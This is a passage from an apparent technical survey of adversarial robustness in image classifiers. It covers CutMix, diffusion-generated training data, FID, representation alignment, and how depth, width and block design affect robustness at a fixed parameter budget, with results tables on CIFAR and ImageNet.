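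The CutMix tests used six networks, all with weight averaging. The attack combines AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, which tries the wrong classes one at a time.

| Network | Robust accuracy, crops only | Robust accuracy, CutMix | Gain | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.52% | 52.28% | 1.8 | −2.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 52.52% | 54.80% | 2.3 | −1.3 |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 57.50% | 3.1 | +1.8 |
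| WRN-34-10 | 55.13% | 58.09% | 3.0 | +1.3 |
| WRN-34-20 | 55.69% | 59.25% | 3.6 | +2.0 |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.17% | 60.07% | 2.9 | +1.2 |

A WRN-28-10 trained with CutMix slightly beat a WRN-70-16 trained without it. But the ResNets gained the least from CutMix and lost clean accuracy, and the gap between ResNet-18 and WRN-70-16 widened from 6.7 to 7.8 points. CutMix probably makes the training task too hard for a very small network.

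CutMix also becomes less useful when the training set includes other new images. In an earlier preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 outside photographs to the training set. With these photographs, CutMix lowered the WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by one percentage point and raised the WRN-70-16's by 0.7 points.

### Generating new training images

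Generated images have largely replaced augmentation as the main source of extra data. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) notes that all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench use generated images. These images usually come from a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

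Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out the procedure:

1. Train a diffusion model on the original training set, which is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the same images.
2. Generate a million or more new images, and use the ordinary classifier to label them.
3. Train the robust network on batches that mix original and generated images, and attack both kinds at every step.

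The training loss is a weighted average of the adversarial losses on the two kinds of image:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)\Big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the label from the ordinary classifier. A common choice for $\alpha$ is 0.3, so that each batch has three original images for every seven generated ones. In a run of 400 epochs with a million generated images, where an epoch means 50,000 images of either kind, the network sees each original image about 120 times and each generated one about 14 times.

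### How images from the same data can help

A diffusion model trained only on the original images can still help train a robust network, because learning to label clean images takes less data than learning to classify attacked ones. Gowal and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached 95.68% accuracy on clean test images after training on the original 50,000. The diffusion model can generate plausible images that lie between and around the originals, and the classifier can label most of them correctly. The robust network can then be trained on attacked versions of these images.

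Synthetic images help only if they aren't near-copies of the original images. In a preprint, Rebuffi and colleagues checked for near-copies by taking 10,000 images from each source. For each one, they used a measure of visual similarity to find the closest match among the training images, the test images and the other images from the same source.

| Source of images | Nearest is a training image | Nearest is a test image | Nearest is from the same source |
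|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | 95.9% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% |
| Diffusion model | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% |
| Outside photographs | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% |

Augmented images stay close to the training images they came from. The diffusion model's images and real photographs from outside the dataset are about as close to test images, which the diffusion model never saw, as to training images.

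Even very poor generated images can slightly improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues fitted a multivariate Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million blurry samples from it. Training on a mix of 80% original images and 20% samples raised a WRN-28-10's robust accuracy by 0.9 points. They also proved that, for a network of unlimited size, generated images are as good as real ones if the labels are correct on realistic images, the generator never produces adversarial examples for the classifier that does the labelling, and every realistic image has some chance of being generated.

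A network of limited size lacks the capacity to learn from many unrealistic images, so the proof for such networks requires the generated images to have the same distribution as the real ones. In a supporting experiment, Gowal and colleagues treated the output of one image generator as the real data and trained networks on a mixture of 99% blurry samples and 1% "real" images from all ten classes. On new "real" images, the WRN-70-16's robust accuracy was 17.4 points higher than the ResNet-18's. The difference between networks shrank as the training mixture came closer to the "real" distribution, so image quality matters most when the network must be small.

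### Measuring image quality with FID

FID, the quality measure in Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted formula, relies on an image classifier called Inception, which converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the average features $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ of the real images ($r$) and generated images ($g$):

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big).$$

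With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated images have 4 and 1, the FID is $1+1=2$.

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million images from each of five generators. Without generated images it reached 54.44%.

| Generator | FID | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack and MultiTargeted) |
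|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE (a variational autoencoder) | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM (a diffusion model) | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Lower FID mostly goes with higher robust accuracy, but StyleGAN2 has a lower FID than DDPM, and training on its images gives a network that is 2.6 points less robust. One reason may be that FID doesn't penalize copying. A generator that reproduced the training set would have an FID of zero and add nothing. Gowal and colleagues saw signs that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorized the training images.

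Label quality matters as well. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model called EDM that can generate images of a requested class, so each image comes with a label. Increasing the number of denoising steps from 5 to 20 lowered FID from 35.54 to 1.82 and raised a WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.78% to 63.35%. Images generated by class, with an FID of 2.48, gave 62.81% accuracy, slightly higher than the 62.45% from images labeled by a classifier, which had a better FID of 1.96.

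### Gains by network size

Training on synthetic images can make a small network more robust than a much larger one trained without them. Gowal and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with 100 million DDPM images, reached 58.50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best earlier WRN-70-16 trained without extra data reached 57.14%, with about 24 times as many parameters.

Wang and colleagues showed that a smaller network can be more robust than larger ones that also trained on synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, their WRN-28-10 trained with 50 million EDM images and reached 38.83% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best network without outside data, a WRN-70-16 with about seven times as many parameters, reached 34.64%, and the best WRN-70-16 with outside photographs reached 36.88%. On CIFAR-10, their best WRN-28-10 used 20 million images and reached 67.31%, compared with 66.11% for the previous best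 WRN-70-16 without outside data and 66.58% for the best with outside photographs.

The better images helped large networks at least as much, though:

| Dataset | Generated images | WRN-28-10 (AutoAttack) | WRN-70-16 (AutoAttack) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million | 67.17% | 70.69% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 million | 35.65% | 38.69% | 3.0 |
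| CIFAR-100 | 50 million | 38.83% | 42.67% | 3.8 |

On both datasets, the gap between the two networks grew with more images and longer training. With 50 million images, the WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs and the WRN-28-10 for 1,600, but this doesn't explain much of the difference, since the WRN-28-10 reached only 67.31% on CIFAR-10 after 2,400 epochs. A small network can therefore beat an older large one with a better generator, but the larger network still does better when both use it, as in the earlier comparisons.

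With training fixed at 400 epochs, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first 500,000 generated images. The WRN-28-10 reached 54.37% with none, 62.76% with 500,000, 63.35% with a million and 64.53% with 50 million. Robust overfitting also disappeared at about 500,000 images. Beyond that, a larger set helps mainly by making longer training worthwhile. With 20 million images and a larger batch size, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it from 54.57% to 53.13%, even with early stopping.

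Wang and colleagues also tried six kinds of augmentation alongside a million generated images. None beat ordinary crops and flips, and CutMix was half a point worse.

### Diffusion representation alignment

A diffusion model's internal features can also guide the classifier's training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) introduces diffusion representation alignment (DRA), which trains the classifier to have features similar to the diffusion model's. These features are useful because a diffusion model, to remove noise from an image, has to represent the image's content in a way that small disturbances don't easily change.

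For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the classifier computes features $h(x')$ from the attacked version $x'$. A frozen diffusion model receives the clean image with slight noise added, along with its label, and computes features $r(x_t,y)$. The two lists of features have different lengths and meanings, so a small three-layer network $g$, called a projection head, translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's. The loss is

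$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\cos\big(g(h(x')),\,r(x_t,y)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual adversarial loss (TRADES for the CIFAR networks) and $\lambda$ is 1.2. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. The projection head learns along with the classifier, but only training uses it. The deployed network has neither the head nor the diffusion model, so its parameter count and inference cost stay the same.

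Huang and colleagues report these gains on CIFAR-10:

| Generated images | Network | Without DRA (AutoAttack) | With DRA (AutoAttack) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 55.27% | 57.71% | 2.4 |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 63.35% | 64.09% | 0.7 |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.31% | 67.86% | 0.6 |
| 20 million | ViT-B/2 | 66.41% | 67.68% | 1.3 |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 71.31% | 72.03% | 0.7 |

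ViT-B/2 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small patches and processes them as a sequence. There is no result for a WideResNet with 50 million images, so the last row can't show how DRA's benefit to a WideResNet changes with more data.

Most of DRA's gain in robust accuracy disappears when the network also trains on synthetic images. The remaining gain is small, but DRA lengthens CIFAR training by only about 4%. With a million synthetic images, 400 epochs with DRA gave slightly higher robust accuracy than 800 epochs without it (64.09% against 63.96%). DRA also raised clean accuracy in every comparison, by between 0.7 and 4.6 points. At 20 million images, its robust accuracy was only 0.1 points above that of the improved KL loss (IKL), but its clean accuracy was one point higher.

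The choice of features seems to matter. Huang and colleagues trained the diffusion model's encoder to classify noisy images instead of denoising them, then used its features as the alignment target. The WRN-28-10's accuracy fell to 62.62%, below the result with no alignment. On ImageNet, training collapsed within a few epochs when the features came from other extractors (DINOv3, MAE or CLIP).

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues found that five million generated images improved a ResNet-152's robust accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 44.44% to 45.30%. Huang and colleagues later used four million images from a recent diffusion model to raise the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, from 49.40% to 54.34% under AutoAttack, and DRA raised it further to 56.42%. Both of Huang and colleagues' ImageNet networks started from weights pretrained on outside images, so better generators may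 not be the only reason for the larger gain.

### Curated real data

Quality matters for real photographs too. In Zimmerli and colleagues' survey of existing models, the selection of training images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Attacks succeeded on 10.3% of the images it had first classified correctly. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many web images did almost as well. Most CLIP models, also trained on web images, were less robust than expected from the amount of data.

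Because of the limits described earlier, the survey can't show how much curation would help an adversarially trained network. Its findings are consistent with the experiments on synthetic images, though, where using a better generator helped more than using a larger set from a worse one.

### The cost of generated images

Training on synthetic images avoids adding parameters to the deployed model but takes more computation. For a set of a million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. Each image took about 20 denoising steps. Adversarial training took even more computation than generating the images. Their best WRN-28-10 was trained on 120 million images over 2,400 epochs, twelve times as many as in a typical 200-epoch run, with ten steps of PGD for each image. This training ran on four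 A100 GPUs, and the WRN-70-16 needed eight. Reusing a published set of generated images avoids the computation needed to generate them, but not the computation needed for adversarial training.

Some gains also depend on outside data. For years the usual source was 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators have withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-28-10 reached 63.05% with 500,000 photographs from it, about the same as Wang and colleagues' 63.35% with a million generated images. So on CIFAR-10, a good generator trained on the original 50,000 images can replace the outside photographs.

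On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, a WRN-28-10 trained without generated images had 21.56% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a million images from a diffusion model trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%. When the diffusion model was trained on all of ImageNet instead, accuracy reached 31.30%. Most of that improvement came from photographs that the classifier never saw directly, so a comparison at a fixed parameter count should account for the generator's training data as well as the classifier's.

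## Depth, width and block design at a fixed parameter budget

The methods in the previous sections change how a network learns but not its architecture. Networks with the same number of parameters can have very different architectures, and in several experiments, choosing a better one improved robustness more than using several times as many parameters did.

### Where a residual network keeps its parameters

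A residual network processes an image in stages, each made of several residual blocks. In a WideResNet, each block contains two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters. A stage's depth is its number of blocks, and its width is the number of channels, or feature maps, that each layer produces. From one stage to the next, the maps' resolution halves in each dimension, and the number of channels usually doubles.

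WRN-34-10 has three stages of five blocks each. A layer with $C$ channels going in and $C$ coming out has $9C^2$ weights, and it applies each weight once at every position of the map:

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Weights per layer | Multiplications per layer | Weights in the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 160 | 230,400 | 236 million | 2.1 million |
| 2 | 256 | 320 | 921,600 | 236 million | 8.8 million |
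| 3 | 64 | 640 | 3,686,400 | 236 million | 35.2 million |

The last stage holds 76% of the network's 46 million parameters but does only about a third of the arithmetic. Removing one block from that stage frees enough parameters to add sixteen blocks to the first stage.

### 125 arrangements of one network

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, trained 125 versions of WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with plain adversarial training. Each stage had 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, and its number of channels was the same in every version. Among the networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy under PGD-20 varied by about six points, and some were more robust than networks with over 80 million.

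The five best networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had 9, 7 and 1 blocks and reached about 54%, compared with about 52% for the standard arrangement, which ranked 45th. The best network has 22 million parameters, half the usual number, but by the counts above it needs about 14% more arithmetic.

Narrowing the last stage worked even better than shortening it. With 256 channels there instead of 640, the network had 17 million parameters and reached 55.0%. This change removed more than a quarter of the arithmetic, so extra computation can't explain the gain. But removing the last stage altogether made the network two points less robust than the standard one.

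Huang, Wang and colleagues then scaled the narrowed network up and down by multiplying all its widths by the same factor:

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 4.3 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 17 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 38 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 68 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The version with 4.3 million parameters was more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, which is more than ten times as large. Increasing the parameter count from 4.3 million to 68 million improved robustness by only 1.3 points. But all these networks trained on only the 50,000 original images, so the larger ones probably had too little data.

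The gains under AutoAttack are less certain. WRN-34-R, the largest network in the table, uses twice the arithmetic of a standard network of its size. With plain adversarial training, it beat WRN-34-12 by 2.3 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.9 under AutoAttack. With TRADES, it was 1.6 points ahead under both attacks. The smaller versions have no AutoAttack results. Narrowing the last stage of VGG-11, a network without residual connections, removed 37% of its parameters and raised its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.8 points.

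### The Lipschitz explanation

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the result with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a fully connected network whose weights are independent Gaussian random numbers, the expected constant satisfies

$$L\le\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of its weights. Wider layers have larger factors, and each extra layer adds another factor. Cutting a layer and its input from 640 units to 256 multiplies the layer's factor by $\sqrt{0.4}$, or 0.63. Over nine such layers, the bound falls by a factor of about 60. A smaller network is therefore smoother, but adversarial training also needs capacity, so the best design has to balance the two.

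The bound doesn't explain why only the last stage should shrink. Cutting any stage by the same proportion lowers the bound by the same factor per layer. In the convolutional version of the bound, each layer's factor also grows with the height and width of the feature map. If all weights have the same variance, a first-stage layer of WRN-34-10 contributes a factor more than twice as large as a last-stage layer. Removing blocks from the first stage should then reduce the bound most, but in the experiments it consistently made the network less robust.

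Huang, Wang and colleagues also measured the sensitivity of trained networks to attacks as the largest change in output per unit change in input that PGD-20 could find, averaged over the test images. Narrowing the last stage lowered this sensitivity. Narrowing the second stage also lowered it but did not improve robustness. Narrowing the first stage made that stage less sensitive, but not the network as a whole.

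They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, while the early layers need their capacity to learn from attacked images. This explanation fits the results, but it is a separate assumption that the theorem doesn't support. The measured constant records how far PGD can move the output, so it is close to being a measure of robustness itself. Its link with robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the cause, and the case for a small last stage rests on the experiments.

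### RobArch and ImageNet

Those experiments used small images and three-stage networks. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 models on ImageNet and kept most of them near the 26 million parameters of ResNet-50, a standard network whose four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. To save time, they used a fast form of adversarial training with one-step attacks, then tested the models against PGD-10 attacks with pixel changes of up to 4/255.

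The best arrangement had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks in its four stages, which raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33%. Removing two of the three last-stage blocks frees 8.9 million parameters, and the thirteen blocks added elsewhere use 9.1 million. Each ResNet-50 block needs about the same amount of arithmetic, so using 27 blocks instead of 16 takes roughly 60% more arithmetic per image. At the other extreme, a network with 1, 4, 2 and 4 blocks reached only 28.80% robust accuracy.

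Peng and colleagues also tested many single changes to ResNet-50:

| Change | Effect on robust accuracy (PGD-10), in points |
|---|---|
| Arranging the blocks 5-8-13-1 | +2.9 |
| Shrinking the image later at the start of the network | +2.7 |
| Adding squeeze-and-excitation modules (2.2 million extra parameters) | +2.2 |
| Splitting each 3 × 3 convolution into two groups of channels | +1.7 |
| 96 channels in the first layer instead of 64 | +1.6 |
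| Removing the first normalization layer in each block | +1.2 |
| Removing one of the three activation layers in each block | −0.1 to −3.4 |
| Spacing out the filter weights to cover a wider area (dilation) | −2.1 |
| Normalizing each image separately instead of across a batch | −21.9 |

Inverted bottlenecks, blocks that are wider in the middle than at the ends, also reduced robustness. Larger filters improved it, but 7 × 7 filters tripled the parameter count to 76 million.

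Combining changes gained less than the sum of their separate gains. Three width changes gained 0.8, 1.7 and 1.6 points separately, but only 0.6 together. Peng and colleagues therefore added changes one at a time and kept only those that still helped. The final model, RobArch-S, combines the six helpful changes in the table with a smoother activation function. It gained 9.5 points, while the separate gains from these seven changes sum to 15.9.

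The final models also had standard adversarial training and an AutoAttack evaluation:

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 63.87% | 34.96% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 68.41% | 38.14% |
| RobArch-S before the last two changes | 26 million | 68.88% | 41.44% |
| RobArch-S | 26 million | 70.17% | 44.14% |

RobArch-S beat a network 2.6 times its size by six points with the same training settings. Of the 9.2 points it gained over ResNet-50, 6.5 came from design changes made before the last two, which were the new activation function and the removal of a normalization layer.

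Some of the single-change results may depend on the fast training method, which uses a one-step attack. When the first layer had 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters, training overfitted to that attack and left the network with less than 1% robust accuracy. Peng and colleagues compared the two training methods on only three of the models, which ranked in the same order under both.

### Deeper and narrower networks

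Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks, including 343 arrangements of depth and 512 of width on CIFAR-10. They held FLOPs fixed rather than parameters. Their rule, RobustScaling, divides blocks among the three stages in the ratio 2:2:1 and sets the stages' width factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1. These factors multiply base widths of 16, 32 and 64 channels. The ratio of total blocks to the sum of the width factors should be 7:3. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and width factors that sum to 30, so by this rule it is much too shallow and wide.

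Their smallest network built this way has three stages of 14, 14 and 7 blocks, with 80, 224 and 192 channels respectively. The last stage holds about a quarter of the parameters. The network was more robust than WRN-70-16, which has fourteen times as many parameters, when both were trained the same way on the original images.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that works for any number of stages. They divided the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks and averaged this ratio over all stages but the last. In a random sample of networks trained on ImageNet, the most robust ones had averages between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50's average is 32, and by the same formula WRN-70-16's is 35 and WRN-28-10's is 60. The smallest RobustScaling network has an average of 10.9, which is inside the range, although Huang, Lu and colleagues derived their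 rule from a different dataset and a different kind of budget. The agreement between the two rules is the best evidence that the standard networks are too wide for their depth.

WRN-34-R conflicts with this advice. Its last stage is small, but it has five blocks per stage and up to 640 channels, so its average is 96. Huang, Lu and colleagues matched its robustness with 3.8 times fewer parameters, so shrinking the last stage seems to provide only part of the available gain.

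The studies also disagree about how to shrink the last stage. Huang, Wang and colleagues preferred narrowing it. They tried 25 combinations of their best depths and widths, and none beat narrowing alone. *RobArch* and *Robust Principles* keep doubling the channels and cut the number of blocks, while RobustScaling cuts both channels and blocks. The RobustScaling result is compatible with that of Huang, Wang and colleagues, because their combinations all left the first two stages at full width, whereas RobustScaling makes those stages narrower and much deeper.

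All the later studies found a limit to useful depth. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that robustness fell rapidly once the number of blocks exceeded 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors. Peng and colleagues reported in both of their papers that training was unstable in very deep, narrow networks.

### Inside the block

The arrangement of layers within each block matters too. Huang, Lu and colleagues rebuilt the blocks of a WRN-70-16 step by step while keeping its parameters between 262 and 270 million and its arithmetic nearly constant. The networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10:

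| Block | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|
| Standard block with two 3 × 3 layers | 56.78% |
| Bottleneck, which narrows the channels before its 3 × 3 layer | 57.49% |
| Bottleneck with parallel groups of channels | 57.50% |
| The same, with the groups also feeding into one another | 59.48% |
| The same, with a modified squeeze-and-excitation module | 60.48% |

Most of the 3.7-point gain came from the last two steps. The bottleneck itself helped only in large networks, and in small ones the standard block was better.

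A squeeze-and-excitation module averages each channel over the whole image, passes the averages through a tiny network, and uses the output to strengthen or weaken each channel. Huang, Lu and colleagues found that the ordinary module reduced robustness by 0.6 points, and fixed this by adding a connection that bypasses the module. *Robust Principles* reports that the ordinary module helps, and attributes the disagreement to the reduction ratio, which determines how much smaller the tiny network's middle layer is than its input. In a WRN-22-10, ratios up to 16 helped and ratios of 32 or more hurt. This can't be the whole explanation, because Huang, Lu and colleagues used a ratio of 16, and the WRN-22-10 gained half a point under AutoAttack at that ratio. Their network was about ten times larger and used different blocks, which may also matter.

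### Automated search

Architecture search looks for good designs automatically. According to *HERCULES* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2026), a search needs a set of possible networks, a strategy for exploring them, and a way to estimate how good each one is using little compute. Estimating robustness is the hard part, because adversarially training every candidate takes too much compute. One method, AdvRush, favours networks whose loss changes smoothly around each image, and another, RACL, estimates Lipschitz constants.

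The results have been modest. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' comparison of networks trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10, AdvRush's network reached 52.90% accuracy under AutoAttack and RACL's reached 51.37%, each with about 33 million parameters. WRN-28-10 reached 51.66% with 36.5 million. RobustResNet-A1, which combines RobustScaling with the new block, reached 54.42% with 19.2 million.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, built a benchmark by adversarially training every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a standard set of 6,466 small designs. This took about 107,000 GPU hours. The resulting tables let researchers test a cheap score against the true ranking. These are the rank correlations with accuracy under PGD after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be a perfect match:

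| Score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy after adversarial training | 0.985 |
| Clean accuracy after ordinary training | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy after ordinary training | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy after ordinary training | 0.382 |

Attacking ordinarily trained networks was a worse guide for the search than measuring their clean accuracy. Even with adversarially trained candidates, scoring by robustness barely helped. The best search strategy found networks averaging 48.1% accuracy under PGD when it scored candidates by PGD accuracy, and 47.8% when it used clean accuracy. The best network in the whole set reached 48.2%.

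The benchmark doesn't hold parameter count fixed, though. Its candidates range from cells full of 3 × 3 convolutions to cells with hardly any weights, and the ten best networks used 3 × 3 convolutions almost everywhere. Network size probably explains part of the high correlation, since it helps both kinds of accuracy.

*Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026), a survey, describes newer searches that evolve designs by repeated mutation and selection. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, gave each candidate ordinary training and combined its clean accuracy $C$ with its FGSM accuracy $A$, measured on the images it had classified correctly:

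$$F=\frac{17}{16/C+1/A}.$$

The *NERO-Net* search uses an average that gives clean accuracy sixteen times the weight of FGSM accuracy. It started from NSGA-Net, an existing design with 3.4 million parameters, and produced a network with 26.7 million. After longer ordinary training, the new network withstood FGSM on 48% of the images it had first classified correctly, but withstood PGD-20 on only 0.1%. After adversarial training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 34.0% on all test images. (The 40% in the *NERO-Net* abstract excludes images that the network misclassified before the attack.) NSGA-Net reached about 40% with an eighth of the parameters. The larger network did better against $\ell_2$ attacks, and Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training settings suited the smaller one. Still, the larger network's resistance to FGSM, a weak attack, after ordinary training did not give it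 an advantage over NSGA-Net under the threat model the search was designed for.

### Vision transformers at equal size

Vision transformers are a larger departure from the usual design. Peng and colleagues collected published AutoAttack results on ImageNet, which allow comparisons at similar sizes:

| Parameters | Transformer | Robust accuracy | Convolutional network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
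| 22 and 26 million | DeiT-S | 35.50% | ResNet-50 with a smoother activation | 35.51% |
| 26 million | XCiT-S12 | 41.78% | RobArch-S | 44.14% |
| 46 million | XCiT-M12 | 45.24% | RobArch-M | 46.26% |
| 104 million | XCiT-L12 | 47.60% | RobArch-L | 48.94% |

The first pair comes from a study that aimed to match model sizes, and neither family is better on both measures. The RobArch networks have one to two points higher robust accuracy than the XCiT transformers, but the transformers have higher clean accuracy at every size, by up to 2.2 points. The two families were also trained differently, which can matter more than architecture. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network modelled on transformers, reached 10.5% accuracy under PGD-10 with Peng and colleagues' fast training, but 41.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, with training designed for it.

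Later results favour transformers more. The 22.8-million-parameter transformer mentioned in the first section reached 49.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than RobArch-L, which has over four times as many parameters, though their training again differed. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million synthetic images, the ViT-B/2 in Huang, Chen and Lin's experiments was 0.9 points behind WRN-28-10, but with 50 million it reached 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16. Transformers of this type usually have about 86 million parameters, a third as many as WRN-70-16. They apply nearly all of these parameters to every patch, so an image of 256 patches takes roughly 22 billion multiplications, about four times as many as WRN-28-10 needs.

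### Gains by network size and amount of data

The figures below show, in percentage points, how far the larger network leads under AutoAttack when both networks have standard layouts and when both have improved ones:

| Source and training | Standard layouts | Improved layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, Lu and colleagues, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| *Robust Principles*, CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 1.7 | 0.2 |
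| *Robust Principles*, CIFAR-10, 1 million synthetic images | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| *Robust Principles*, CIFAR-100, 1 million synthetic images | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| *Robust Principles*, ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The standard CIFAR networks are WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16, and *Robust Principles* keeps their parameter counts. The improved pair from Huang, Lu and colleagues has 19 million and 147 million parameters. On ImageNet, the smaller networks have 26 million parameters, and the redesign cuts the larger ones from 127 million to 104 million.

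In *Robust Principles*, the gap shrank every time, which few of the training methods in earlier sections achieved. With a million synthetic images, the redesigned WRN-28-10 reached 65.11% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the standard WRN-70-16's 65.02%. One likely reason the gap shrank is that WRN-28-10's proportions are further from the recommended range, so the redesign can improve it more.

However, the baselines make the effect look larger than it is. Peng and colleagues' standard WRN-28-10 reached 61.66% with a million synthetic images, while Wang and colleagues got 63.35% with the same architecture and number of images. Against Wang and colleagues' figures, the redesign narrows the gap from 2.2 points to 1.2, a reduction of a little under half. In Huang, Lu and colleagues' results, by contrast, the larger network gained more from the redesign.

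More training data usually reduces the benefit of a better layout. WRN-34-R's advantage over WRN-34-12 fell from 1.6 points with TRADES to 0.6 when the training set included 500,000 outside photographs. RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-28-10 by 2.8 points with basic training and by 1.9 with CutMix and weight averaging. With outside photographs, it beat the best WRN-28-10 in Huang, Lu and colleagues' comparison by 0.9. For the redesigned WRN-70-16, the gain was 1.9 points without synthetic images, 1.3 with a million and 0.4 with 50 million. That last gain raised the CIFAR-10 record from 70.69% to 71.07%, but repeating the two training runs might not reproduce such a small difference.

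The small network, WRN-28-10, showed no such decline at a million images. The redesign gained 3.5 points both with and without the extra images, but with them it gained only 1.8 points over Wang and colleagues' stronger baseline. *Robust Principles* has no result for a small network with 50 million images, the case that matters most for a fixed parameter budget.

Bartoldson and colleagues' WRN-82-8 beat a WRN-70-16 by 0.9 points. It has 13 blocks per stage and averages 15 channels per block, close to the recommended range, while the WRN-70-16 averages 35. Their formula, which ignores layout, explains less than half of that lead, so the deeper and narrower shape may have contributed to the rest, even with hundreds of millions of training images.

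## Activation functions and changes made after training

RobArch-S gets part of its robustness from a smoother activation function. An activation function is the simple function that a network applies to the output of most of its layers, and designers can change it without changing the network's layout. They can even alter the values that pass between layers after the network has been trained. These changes add few or no parameters, but some of them also interfere with the attacks used to measure robustness.

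### The kink in ReLU

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 for negative inputs to 1 for positive ones. Xie and colleagues argued in 2020 that this jump weakens adversarial training, which uses gradients both to attack the images and to update the weights.

Suppose one step of PGD lowers a ReLU neuron's input from 0.01 to −0.01. The gradient passes through the neuron in full before the step and not at all afterwards. Because the gradient on one side of zero is a poor guide to the other side, the attack may move some pixels in an unhelpful direction and produce a weaker adversarial image. The network then trains on easier examples than it should.

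SiLU, a smooth alternative, has no jump:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

SiLU's slope is 0.495 at −0.01 and 0.505 at 0.01, so moving between these inputs barely changes the gradient. At −1 the slope is still 0.07, whereas ReLU would block the gradient. GELU, another common choice, has a similar shape, and neither SiLU nor GELU has learned parameters.

Smooth activations also give better gradients to anyone attacking the finished network. Gradient masking is therefore an unlikely explanation for any robustness they add.

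### SiLU in a ResNet-50

Peng and colleagues changed only the activation function in a ResNet-50, keeping the fast, one-step ImageNet training and the 4/255 limit of their other tests.

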